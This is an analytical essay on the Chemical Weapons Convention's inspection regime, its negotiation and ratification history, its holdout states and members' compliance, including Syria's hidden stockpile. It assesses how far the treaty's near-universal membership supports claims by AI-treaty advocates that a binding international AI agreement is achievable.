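# The Chemical Weapons Convention's near-universal membership as evidence that broad AI treaties are achievable

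## What does the Convention require, and what is it said to prove about AI?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons outright and opens its members' factories and military sites to international inspectors. Of the 197 states that could join, 193 have done so. Some people who want a binding international agreement on advanced AI cite the Convention as evidence that almost all governments will accept strict limits on a dangerous technology and let outsiders check their compliance.

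The Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. By signing, a government announces that it intends to join. It is bound only once it ratifies, which usually means winning approval at home and then lodging a formal consent, in this case with the United Nations. States that had not signed by April 1997 can still join by accession, a single step that replaces signing and ratifying. Members are legally called "states parties". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counts one state that signed and never ratified and three that never signed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. On its website, it describes the Convention as the "world's most successful international disarmament treaty" for eliminating a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

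### The duties, and a ban that turns on purpose

Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, as published by the OPCW, sets out the core duties. Each state party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, to transfer them to anyone, to use them, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do any of this. It must also destroy its chemical weapons and the factories that make them, along with any chemical weapons it abandoned on another member's territory. Police may still use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

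Such a ban is difficult to draft because many of the ingredients are ordinary industrial goods. The Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by its intended use, a rule called the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical or precursor (a substance from which one can make it) counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This includes toxic chemicals that have not been invented yet. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine, as well as protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Chlorine, for example, is used to disinfect drinking water and appears on none of the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, but a cylinder of it dropped on a town is a chemical weapon.

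The weak point is that inspectors cannot see intentions, but the Convention's wording on types and quantities gives them something to measure. A firm that holds fifty tonnes of a precursor and has no product to make from it would need to explain why.

### Declarations, schedules and routine inspections

Verification starts with a declaration, which each state must make within 30 days of becoming bound by the Convention. The state must say whether it has chemical weapons, exactly where they are and how many, and how it plans to destroy them. It must also declare every plant that has produced such weapons on its territory since 1 January 1946, and any weapons it has transferred or received since that date. The Convention lets a state leave out weapons that it buried before 1977 and has not dug up, or that it dumped at sea before 1985. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical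 agents, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and have since destroyed all of it.

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what a state must report about its civilian industry and where inspectors routinely go. The ban itself is not limited to the listed chemicals. *Fundamental Provisions*, by the Indian authority, explains that the drafters chose the chemicals for the schedules by toxicity, past use in war and commercial value.

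- Schedule 1 holds chemicals with high value as weapons and little or no industrial use. The Novichok nerve agents are an example, and the members added them only in 2020. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.
- Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use. Thiodiglycol goes into inks and dyes, and it is also a direct precursor of mustard gas.
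- Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

A much larger group, the "discrete organic chemicals", falls outside the schedules and includes most carbon compounds. Plants that make them in large amounts must also report and may be inspected.

Routine inspections check these declarations. At military sites, inspectors confirm the declared stocks and watch their destruction. At industrial sites, they check that a plant does what its owner has reported. The American Chemical Society describes the industrial visits as "cooperative events", in which the team verifies a declaration rather than investigates. These visits can therefore expose a false or careless declaration at a known site, but they are not meant to find unknown sites.

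The OPCW has three organs. All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which adopts the budget and takes the main decisions. An Executive Council of 41 members, elected for two years, supervises daily business and handles compliance disputes. The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, employs the inspectors. For 2026 the OPCW (2025) budgeted about 82.9 million euros, some 40 per cent of it for verification, and approved 210 industry inspections, rising to 241 in 2027. The Conference said it expected "an adequate number of inspectors" to be in place, but its decision gave no figure. In its statement on *Agenda Item 13* (2025), India pressed for the higher number of inspections and pointed out that 241 a year had been normal before the COVID-19 pandemic.

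When the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in 2015, just over 80 of its 191 members had chemical plants that came under the inspection rules. The remaining hundred or so had reporting duties and had to pass new laws, but received no routine visits to industry. So although 193 states have accepted the obligation to allow intrusive inspection, fewer than half had plants subject to routine inspection in 2015.

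### One plant, from declaration to report

If a plant in England makes 500 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical, British law obliges the company to report its output to the UK National Authority. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes most of the process. The reporting threshold is 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine (elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas). The company enters its figures in a secure database. The authority, an office within the department that deals with about 350 organisations a year, combines them with other organisations' figures and sends the national declaration to The Hague within 90 days of the year's end. Britain filed its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025.

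In most years, a producer only has to declare its production. In 2025, 66 British organisations declared production of this kind and the OPCW inspected three such sites, so the chance of an inspection was roughly one in twenty.

If the OPCW picks the plant, it must give the government at least 120 hours' notice. The inspectors enter the country at an agreed airport or port, and officials escort them to the site. In its guide to these visits, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells escorts to protect the firm's confidential information and clear up the inspectors' doubts. Plant staff brief the team, which then has up to 24 hours to tour the site and compare what it finds with the declaration. It looks especially for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. It may take samples, as inspectors did at one of the three British plants in 2025. Before leaving, the inspectors discuss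 their preliminary findings with the officials and the company. The government can comment on their factual report before it goes to the Director-General.

For a law-abiding company, an inspection is more like an audit than a raid. Britain had five inspections in 2025, including two at the defence laboratory at Porton Down, and none left an unresolved issue.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

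A state could cheat by leaving a site off its declaration. The remedy is the challenge inspection, which no member has yet requested. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows any state party that suspects a breach to demand an inspection of any place under another state party's control, declared or not.

The accusing state sends its inspection request, with the grounds for its suspicion, to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the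 decision. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead, whereas in international bodies the side that wants action usually has to find the votes.

The accused state gets twelve hours' notice of a challenge inspection, but five days may pass before inspectors enter the site. *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the annex with the detailed procedure, allows the state to dispute the site's perimeter and gives it up to 108 hours from the team's arrival in the country to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile the inspectors watch the exits, photograph traffic and take air and soil samples around the perimeter. They may check vehicles that leave, but not people or their private cars. Once the inspection begins, it may last 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees. Five days would be enough to remove a few flasks or a box of papers without leaving traces, but it would be hard to clear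 away a nerve agent production line that way.

Inside the site, inspections follow managed access rules, which are meant to protect military and commercial secrets. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a room. But it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting the team look in from the doorway.

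A state can follow all of these rules and still leave the inspectors unsure, so the annex requires them to report how much access they got as well as what they found. The Executive Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

### Who draws the lesson for AI

The most obvious link between the Convention and AI is Ahmet Üzümcü, a former Director-General of the OPCW. He signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched at the United Nations in September 2025 for governments to agree on international prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026. In his published comment, he calls preventing "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity" from AI a vital common interest, but he does not mention the Convention.

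The organisers make the comparison themselves in a list of questions and answers, which they warn may not reflect every signatory's view. When answering whether AI red lines are even possible, they cite history as evidence that cooperation on high-stakes risks is "entirely achievable". The Convention is one of several treaties they mention, and they cite it for its verification body and the destruction of all declared stockpiles, not for the size of its membership. Their model for an AI inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

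*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* makes the narrower claim that treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons "provide some precedent for ways to verify compliance". It appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone. They expect states to join a ban because leaders who understood the danger would fear for their own lives, and because the powers that understood it could deter the rest, by force as a last resort. Their argument therefore depends on whether leaders come to share that fear, not on how many states joined the Convention.

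Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, so his view is not independent of theirs, though he is the most careful of the three. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk presenting a draft treaty, Scher (2025) said that the treaty's elements had been "done before to some extent". He was answering people who dismiss the whole idea as crazy, not claiming that such a treaty would be normal or easy. He then listed differences that weaken his case: private companies build AI, the same progress makes it both more useful and more dangerous, the expected profits are enormous, and the world does not yet see it as a threat the way it sees poison gas. He also gave one difference in his favour: a superintelligence out of control would destroy even the state that built it. He borrowed the challenge inspection from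 the Convention as a way to investigate a suspected secret data centre.

### Three readings of the claim

These advocates use the Convention for different jobs, and it helps to keep the jobs apart.

The Convention shows that nearly every state can agree to ban a class of weapons made from dual-use materials (those with both civilian and military uses) and to accept inspections. One example is enough to prove that such a treaty is possible, even with four states outside it. The Convention is therefore a good reply to the claim that governments never accept such terms, but a weak one to objections specific to AI, such as the money at stake or the difficulty of seeing what a computer is doing.

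Those who treat the Convention as a template want to copy its parts, as Scher does with challenge inspections. The number of members hardly matters for this purpose, since five states could adopt managed access just as well as 193 could. The case for copying a mechanism depends on whether it worked for chemicals and whether it would still work for chips, software and research. Challenge inspections have never been used, so there is no record of how well they work.

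The boldest reading is a forecast that, because the Convention won 193 members, an AI treaty is likely to win a similar number. The three sources here rightly put little weight on this inference. A single treaty, chosen because it succeeded, cannot show how often such treaties succeed. The red lines organisers' list also includes the Mine Ban Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which they praise as binding agreements reached even though the largest military powers refused to join. A forecaster would have to explain why an AI treaty should turn out like the Chemical Weapons Convention rather than those two, and that depends on why the chemical powers joined.

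## How did the Convention win 193 members?

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, long before governments agreed to give up the weapons themselves. It let states go on developing and storing gas (White, 2025, *Implementing the Convention on the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*), and many governments reserved the right to reply in kind. Cautious militaries therefore kept arsenals in case an enemy used gas first. By the 1970s and 1980s an estimated 25 states were developing chemical weapons, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office.

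### Geneva, 1968 to 1992

Chemical weapons went onto the agenda of the disarmament talks in Geneva in August 1968, and diplomats set up a working group in March 1980. Histories of the Convention give the length of the negotiation as twelve to twenty years, depending on the starting date they use. Little happened for much of that time. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* attributes the change of pace to an American draft treaty in 1984 and to Iraq's use of gas in its war with Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from foreign firms, and in 1985 several Western governments formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls on such goods.

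Vice-President George Bush presented the American draft on 18 April 1984. It called for inspections "anytime, anywhere", as the slogan went, with no right to refuse. The Soviet Union dismissed the draft at once, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, but negotiators later used it as the basis of their text. In August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory challenge inspections without a right of refusal, which meant that American bases and laboratories could face them too. The United States then retreated, and in July 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a milder procedure. The final treaty includes managed access rules and allows delays before inspectors enter a site. During the ratification debate, one senator who supported the treaty praised the Bush administration for having rejected "overly broad" inspections (Congressional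 Record, 1997).

Meanwhile the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest arsenals, were negotiating directly. In September 1989 they agreed to exchange data on their stocks and hold trial inspections. On 1 June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The agreement was still not in operation in 2003, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress*, a report by the Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress. But signing it showed the other negotiators in Geneva that both countries were ready to disarm. In May 1991 Bush also promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once a convention took effect.

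After that, negotiators finished the text quickly. Australia offered a compromise draft in March 1992, the German chairman of the talks circulated a complete text in June, and the conference adopted the treaty on 3 September. John Walker, a British official who had worked on chemical arms control since 1985, partly credits the end of the Cold War. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (2022), he calls the treaty a major breakthrough, especially for its inspections of civilian industry.

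In January 1993, 130 states signed the Convention in Paris within two days, but ratification took longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship* records 160 signatures but only 61 ratifications by mid-1996. The treaty could not enter into force until 180 days after the 65th ratification, which came from Hungary on 31 October 1996. Any 65 states could meet the threshold, so the 180 days began before either the United States or Russia had ratified, giving the US Senate a deadline of 29 April 1997.

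### The Senate fight of April 1997

President Bill Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 13 votes to 5 in April 1996, asking for 7 conditions and 11 declarations. The full Senate was due to vote that September, but the White House called off the vote because it lacked the 67 votes that a treaty needs. When the treaty came back the following April, the resolution to ratify it had 33 conditions.

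Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the committee, opened the debate against the treaty. He said it "is not global, it is not verifiable, and it will not work" (Congressional Record, 23 April 1997). He argued that Libya, Iraq, Syria and North Korea would stay outside it, while Americans would feel safe when they were not. Four former defence secretaries, Dick Cheney, Donald Rumsfeld, James Schlesinger and Caspar Weinberger, also urged rejection. The opponents' colleagues accepted their point about verification in one of the agreed conditions, which refers to the intelligence community's "low level of confidence" in its ability to monitor compliance.

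Their most specific complaint concerned Article X, which provides for help to members facing chemical attack, and Article XI, which protects peaceful trade in chemicals. Cheney called them "a formula for greatly accelerating the proliferation of chemical warfare capabilities", arguing that a government such as Iran's could join, claim a right to defensive and chemical-manufacturing equipment, and turn both to military use. The administration and a group of arms control lawyers replied that Article I, which forbids helping anyone to acquire chemical weapons, governs the rest of the treaty. Article X also lets each member choose what help to give, which can be just money or medicine. These points answer the claim that the treaty obliged Washington to arm Iran, but they are a weaker answer to Helms's other worry, that Russia or China might use Article XI as cover for sales they wanted to make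 anyway.

The supporters argued that America would be better off inside the treaty than outside it. America was destroying its own stocks regardless, they said, so it would give up nothing it meant to keep and would gain the right to inspect other countries. If it stayed out, it would have no seat on the Executive Council while the council settled the detailed rules, and no American could work as an inspector. In a statement collected in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997), Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the chemical industry would also lose $600 million of business a year. The industry lobbied for the treaty and warned senators that rejection would put at risk "thousands of good-paying American jobs".

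Both sides had agreed on 28 of the 33 conditions and disputed the other five. One would have made the United States wait to ratify until Russia had, and another until North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iraq and other suspected possessors had. A third would have required changes to Articles X and XI, and a fourth a high degree of confidence in detecting cheating. The last would have barred inspectors from countries such as Iran. The Senate removed all five by roll call.

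Even then, the outcome depended on a letter Clinton sent on 24 April to Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, about what he would do if other members misused Articles X and XI. Senator Slade Gorton read the letter as a promise to withdraw from the treaty and switched to yes. Joe Biden, who led for the Democrats, described it as a much weaker promise to consult Congress about withdrawing. Lott called the letter an "ironclad commitment" and announced his support that night. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats voted for it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Senate Approves Treaty To Ban Chemical War*, so 29 of the 55 Republicans must have too.

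The United States ratified the next day, as the 75th state to do so. The Convention entered into force four days later with 87 parties. Some of the twelve states that joined in between may have been waiting for the United States, though the deadline alone would explain their hurry.

### What the conditions cost verification

Most of the 28 conditions, printed in full in the Congressional Record (1997), deal with reports to Congress, money and the rights of the Senate. One caps the yearly American contribution at $25 million, which barely constrained an organisation whose whole budget was about $55 million in 2001. Another preserves some military uses of tear gas. A third requires the government to get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, before a challenge inspection if the site's owner objects. The president must also certify every year that the Australia Group remains effective,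 and the State Department was still issuing these certifications in 2020.

Condition 18 did more harm because it forbids sending any sample taken on American soil to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW relies on a network of approved laboratories in several countries so that no government has to take another's word for a result. Under Condition 18, a sample from a suspect plant in the United States goes to an American laboratory, and everyone else must trust its result. The Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004) reports that laboratory analysis of samples exposed Iraq's long-denied work on the nerve agent VX. The OPCW's portable equipment cannot replace such analysis, because designers deliberately limited what the equipment can identify.

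Congress added two more exemptions in the October 1998 law that put the treaty into effect in the United States. Under the U.S. Code, the president may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Convention contains no such right. The law also exempts some chemical by-products and waste streams from reporting, largely to spare paper mills.

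India and Russia took steps to copy the American exemptions, according to Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?*, and the Arms Control Association later reported that China and even some American allies were also threatening to copy them. It is hard to say how much this has reduced detection, because inspectors seldom take samples and nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection that a president could refuse. The delay to inspections can be measured, since the United States filed its industrial declarations three years late, in May 2000, and inspectors could not visit American chemical companies until then. European plants took most of the visits instead, until their governments refused to accept any more in 1999.

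The exemptions may have helped win the 74 votes. Tucker says that the Clinton administration accepted them in a deal with Senate leaders. But Gorton, one of the few senators to explain a late change of mind in detail, singled out the conditions on military protection, search warrants and tear gas, and then the letter, and did not mention samples.

### Russia, and the slow climb to 193

Clinton had argued that the best way to get Russia to ratify was for the United States to ratify first. Russia ratified in November 1997, about six months after the Senate vote. This sequence is consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it, because Russia had its own reasons to avoid being the only country with a large chemical weapons stockpile outside the Convention.

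Russia could not afford to carry out the treaty. It had inherited about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent from the Soviet Union, and destroying it would cost an estimated $6 billion. The US Senate had told the president to reject any Russian attempt to make ratification depend on American money. Russia joined anyway, accepting a deadline it had little hope of meeting. Foreign governments promised to help, but by early 2004 Russia had received only $286 million of the about $1.9 billion pledged, according to the head of its munitions agency.

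Membership reached 143 by early 2001 and a little over 150 by the autumn of 2003, when the OPCW's Executive Council adopted an action plan for universality. The plan aimed for full membership by the treaty's tenth anniversary in 2007. It used named contacts, regional meetings, help with drafting laws, and yearly reports on which states had not yet joined. About two dozen of those states had already signed, so many of them just had to get a bill through a busy parliament. By 2009 there were 188 members. The plan's exact share of that growth is difficult to determine, but one would expect such help to matter to small states with no chemical weapons and little chemical industry.

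Persuasion mattered less for the states that had worried the Senate. Libya joined in January 2004, after sanctions, intercepted shipments and the invasion of Iraq had frightened its ruler. Iraq joined in 2009 under the government that replaced Saddam Hussein's. Syria joined in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It later turned out to have kept some of its chemical weapons programme. Three of the four countries that Helms said would stay out eventually joined, but none did so because diplomats had persuaded them of the benefits.

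Somalia had become the 189th member earlier in 2013, and Syria was the 190th. Myanmar, which had signed in 1993, joined in August 2015, and Angola joined that October. Palestine became the 193rd and most recent member in June 2018.

### Two votes and 95 per cent of the weapons

Each member has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, but members did not give up equal amounts of chemical weapons. The eight possessor states declared 72,304 tonnes of agent between them, a total that IDSA (2023), a defence institute in New Delhi, also reports. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes. The Arms Control Association gives 31,500 metric tons for the United States, which cannot be right, because adding Russia's 40,000 gives more than the 69,863 tonnes that the American, Russian, Indian and South Korean stocks totalled in 2001. The American figure makes sense in short tons of 907 kilograms, which gives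 about 28,600 tonnes.

The sum is then:

(40,000 + 28,600) ÷ 72,304 = 0.949

Two of the 193 members had held about 95 per cent of the declared chemical weapons. Six others had held about 3,700 tonnes between them, and the other 185 declared none.

Those 185 gave up the option of building an arsenal later, and those with chemical industries let inspectors in. A few, such as France, Britain, China and Iran, declared factories that had once made chemical weapons. But most of them only had to file paperwork and pay a modest bill.

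The Convention had 87 parties when it entered into force, but Russia's absence left more than half of the chemical weapons, by weight, outside it. If the US Senate had voted no and Russia had also stayed out, the treaty could still have had 191 members while covering about a twentieth of the weapons.

### Why they joined

People who study the Convention's success tend to offer four explanations. The first is that chemical weapons had little military value. Every living former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff from the previous twenty years supported ratification, including Colin Powell, who said that it affected no Pentagon programme. They would have been unlikely to support it if they had wanted to keep the weapons. This helps to explain the American decision, but the United States had a rich army with gas masks, precision bombs and a nuclear arsenal. The explanation does not hold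 everywhere. Iraq found gas useful against Iranian infantry, and Soviet chemists went on developing new nerve agents while their diplomats negotiated the ban.

A second explanation is that the main possessors had already decided to disarm. The dates are good evidence for this. Congress ordered the destruction of the existing American stockpile in 1985, more than seven years before the treaty opened for signature, and even Helms said that the weapons would be destroyed with or without it. The treaty gave the Army more time, because one of the 28 conditions replaced an American deadline of 2004 with the Convention's deadline of 2007. But the 1985 law covered only older, ready-mixed weapons. In 1987 the United States began making a new "binary" type, which combines two less toxic chemicals in flight, and it gave up that programme only when agreement with Moscow was close. The negotiations may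 therefore have influenced the decision to disarm as well as benefited from it. The 1990 agreement shows that Russia was willing to disarm, but it lacked the money, so it is hard to say that it had a plan.

The third is that the chemical industry preferred inspection to exclusion. Companies had helped from early on. The United States held a trial inspection at a private plant in February 1989, and other countries then ran their own. Tucker found that once real inspections began, American firms were generally willing to compromise with the inspectors, while government officials refused. This is strong evidence about why a country would join if it had large chemical exports and companies that could reach its legislators, but it does little to explain why the many members with no plants to inspect joined.

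The fourth factor, restrictions on trade with non-members, gave industry more reason to fear exclusion. The restrictions vary across the Convention's three schedules of chemicals and are strictest for the chemicals that are traded least. Members have been barred from trading Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members since the Convention took effect, but these chemicals have almost no commercial market. For Schedule 2, the Convention at first required only certificates from the buyer's government, then banned the trade from 29 April 2000. That ban affects some commercial trade, but not much. Schedule 3 covers the bulk chemicals, which account for most of the trade by value, and non-members can still buy them if their governments certify how they will be used. Members could have considered harsher measures from 2002, and the Arms Control Association urged them to extend the ban, but they never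 did.

These four explanations can't really be separated in the American case, because all four were reasons to ratify in April 1997 and senators who voted yes cited several of them at once. Other countries' decisions help a little more. Libya and Syria joined under threat, which none of the four explanations covers. The small states that joined after 2003 had no weapons to value, no disarmament to plan and little industry to protect. Trade may have played some part in their decisions, but it probably mattered more that joining required little of them.

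The effect of the trade restrictions can also be tested fairly cleanly, because they apply to every non-member alike. Israel, Egypt and North Korea have been subject to the Schedule 2 ban since 2000 and have not joined, so they could evidently tolerate losing that trade. But the threat of losing it was a good reason to ratify for a government that had chemical exports and no wish to keep the weapons, such as the United States in 1997.

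## Who stayed outside, and have the members complied?

The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) lists Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan as the only states outside the Convention in August 2025, and none of them has announced joining since. The first three, which have put up with the trade ban since 2000, are the ones other governments suspect of having chemical weapons. South Sudan is a poor country that has repeatedly said it will join.

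### Israel and Egypt

Israel signed on 13 January 1993, the day the treaty opened for signature, and attends the yearly conference as an observer. It has neither confirmed nor denied having chemical weapons. The researcher Jean Pascal Zanders explains on The Trench, his website on disarmament, that a state that has only signed is still committed to the overall ban on acquiring, holding and using chemical weapons. But inspectors cannot visit Israel, and Israel has no claim on the members' help if someone attacks it with gas.

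Israel's stated reasons for not ratifying have changed over the years. In September 2013 a foreign ministry spokesman, Yigal Palmor, gave several (The Forward, *Israel Won’t Ratify Chemical Arms Treaty Before Its Neighbors Do, Officials Say*). He said that other countries in the region that had used chemical weapons, or were improving them, had not joined and had indicated that they would stay out even if Israel ratified. He added that some of them denied Israel's right to exist, and that armed groups acting for them were also a threat. Syria, the neighbour with the largest known arsenal, joined within days, but Israel still did not ratify.

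In November 2025 Eshcar (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nadav Eshcar*, told the conference on behalf of Israel, which has not ratified the Convention, that the Middle East suffered from a "systematic culture of non-compliance". He called the Convention "an empty promise for Iran", a member since 1997, and accused Iran of making munitions filled with fentanyl-type drugs. The OPCW has made no such finding. Israel's objection is more than an excuse, because Syria did cheat after joining. But Eshcar did not say what would change Israel's mind, and a sceptic could say that a government with no wish to ratify will always find a reason.

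Egypt's objection is mainly about Israel's nuclear programme, not chemical weapons. Its officials have said over the years that Egypt would sign only if Israel joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and opened its reactor at Dimona to inspectors. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and many outsiders believe it kept a chemical weapons programme afterwards. It seems unwilling to give up the chemical option until Israel makes a nuclear concession.

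Syria once set the same condition as Egypt but dropped it within weeks when the United States threatened air strikes, so enough pressure can make a country abandon such a condition. Egypt, an American partner, faces no such threat. Better inspection rules or more technical help would not address Israel's objection, which is about its enemies, or Egypt's, which is about nuclear weapons.

### North Korea and South Sudan

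The OPCW's reports for 2024 and 2025 both record that North Korea did not formally respond to attempts at contact or to invitations. In The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty* (2015), Zanders called North Korea the simplest of the remaining problems because, without any diplomatic contact, the chance of it joining soon was "as good as zero". The usual inducements, such as trade, technical help and a say in decisions, have little influence on a country this isolated.

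South Korea's defence ministry has for years estimated that North Korea holds 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical agent. No outsider has counted the stockpile, and the range is wide, so the estimate is best treated as an adversary's informed guess. If it is roughly right, North Korea holds about as much as the six smaller possessor states declared in total.

There is better evidence that North Korea has at least some nerve agent. On 13 February 2017 two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Malaysian government chemists identified the poison. The United States concluded in 2018 that North Korea was responsible, which North Korea denies. An assassination takes only a few drops, so we can infer almost nothing from it about the size of the stockpile. Although the attack took place in Malaysia,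 a member state, the Convention gave Malaysia no right to inspect anything in North Korea.

South Sudan has no known chemical weapons and no objection to the treaty. Its cabinet approved membership in August 2017, and that December its representative told the members that it had "all but concluded" joining, as the OPCW reported in *South Sudan to Join Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017). Six years later, its foreign minister and the OPCW's Director-General met in Algiers and promised to complete the accession as soon as possible, according to the OPCW's annual report for 2024. By June 2024 South Sudan had a new foreign minister, and the Director-General wrote to remind him of the promise. The OPCW's *Attendance and Participation by Non-Signatory States at the Thirtieth Session* (2025) records that the conference gave South Sudan observer status again in November 2025 because it had neither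 signed nor acceded.

South Sudan has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it joined the Biological Weapons Convention on 15 February 2023, according to PGA's *South Sudan becomes the 185th State Party to the Biological Weapons Convention*. The biological treaty has no inspectors and requires much less paperwork, so the burden of declarations and new laws may be delaying South Sudan's entry into the chemical one. War and frequent changes of ministers probably matter as much, since many other states joined the Chemical Weapons Convention first and wrote their laws later.

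### Destroying the declared weapons

The members' clearest success has been destroying the weapons they declared. According to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes and confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the United States, the last declared possessor, had finished. Members also declared 97 chemical weapons factories, which they have destroyed or converted to peaceful use.

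Russia and the United States took much longer to destroy their chemical weapons than the treaty allowed. The deadline was 2007, with one possible extension of five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of the Convention. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. Russia was delayed because it was short of money. In the United States, people living near some of the depots objected to incinerators, so the government had to build plants that neutralised the agents chemically instead.

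In 2011, as the extended deadline approached, the members decided that the late countries should finish as soon as they could and report more often. They set no penalty, and only Iran voted against the decision. A penalty would probably not have helped, since both big possessors were still destroying their weapons and inspectors knew where the rest were. The total includes only what governments chose to declare, which is a larger weakness.

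### Syria, 2013 to 2026

Syria joined on 14 September 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Foreign ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014. All the declared chemicals and facilities have since been destroyed, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Syria's declaration was false. An OPCW team began checking it in 2014 and eventually listed 26 issues, and Syria has settled seven of them. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared.

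Meanwhile the attacks continued. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed Syrian government forces for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for the sarin attack that killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. That November, Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate in the UN Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to set up their own investigation team with the power to name those responsible. Its first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in a single week of March 2017. In 2024 the team also held Islamic State responsible for a mustard gas attack at Marea. Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the government had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

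In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind the March 2017 attacks, declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold any office in the organisation, according to the Oman Observer. No member had been punished this way before, but it had little effect on President Bashar al-Assad, who kept his hidden weapons and Russia's support.

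Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors in. The OPCW believes that more than 100 sites may have been part of the programme, on top of the 26 that Assad's government declared. Since March 2025 its teams have visited more than 20 of them, interviewed former weapons experts and collected dozens of boxes of documents. Samples from rotting, buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites in the northern coastal area and the centre of the country.

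On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Qatar submitted the proposal with 66 co-sponsors, and the Council adopted it by consensus. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all the 2020 measures before regaining its rights. But in November 2025 the Conference allowed the Council to decide based on "any progress made", and said that this set no precedent. On 24 May 2026, the Director-General reported that Syria had still completed none of the measures. The members therefore rewarded a new government's cooperation before the work was done. That seems sensible, since the people who hid the weapons had lost power, but the restoration of Syria's vote does not show that the country is free of chemical weapons.

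### Russia and Sudan

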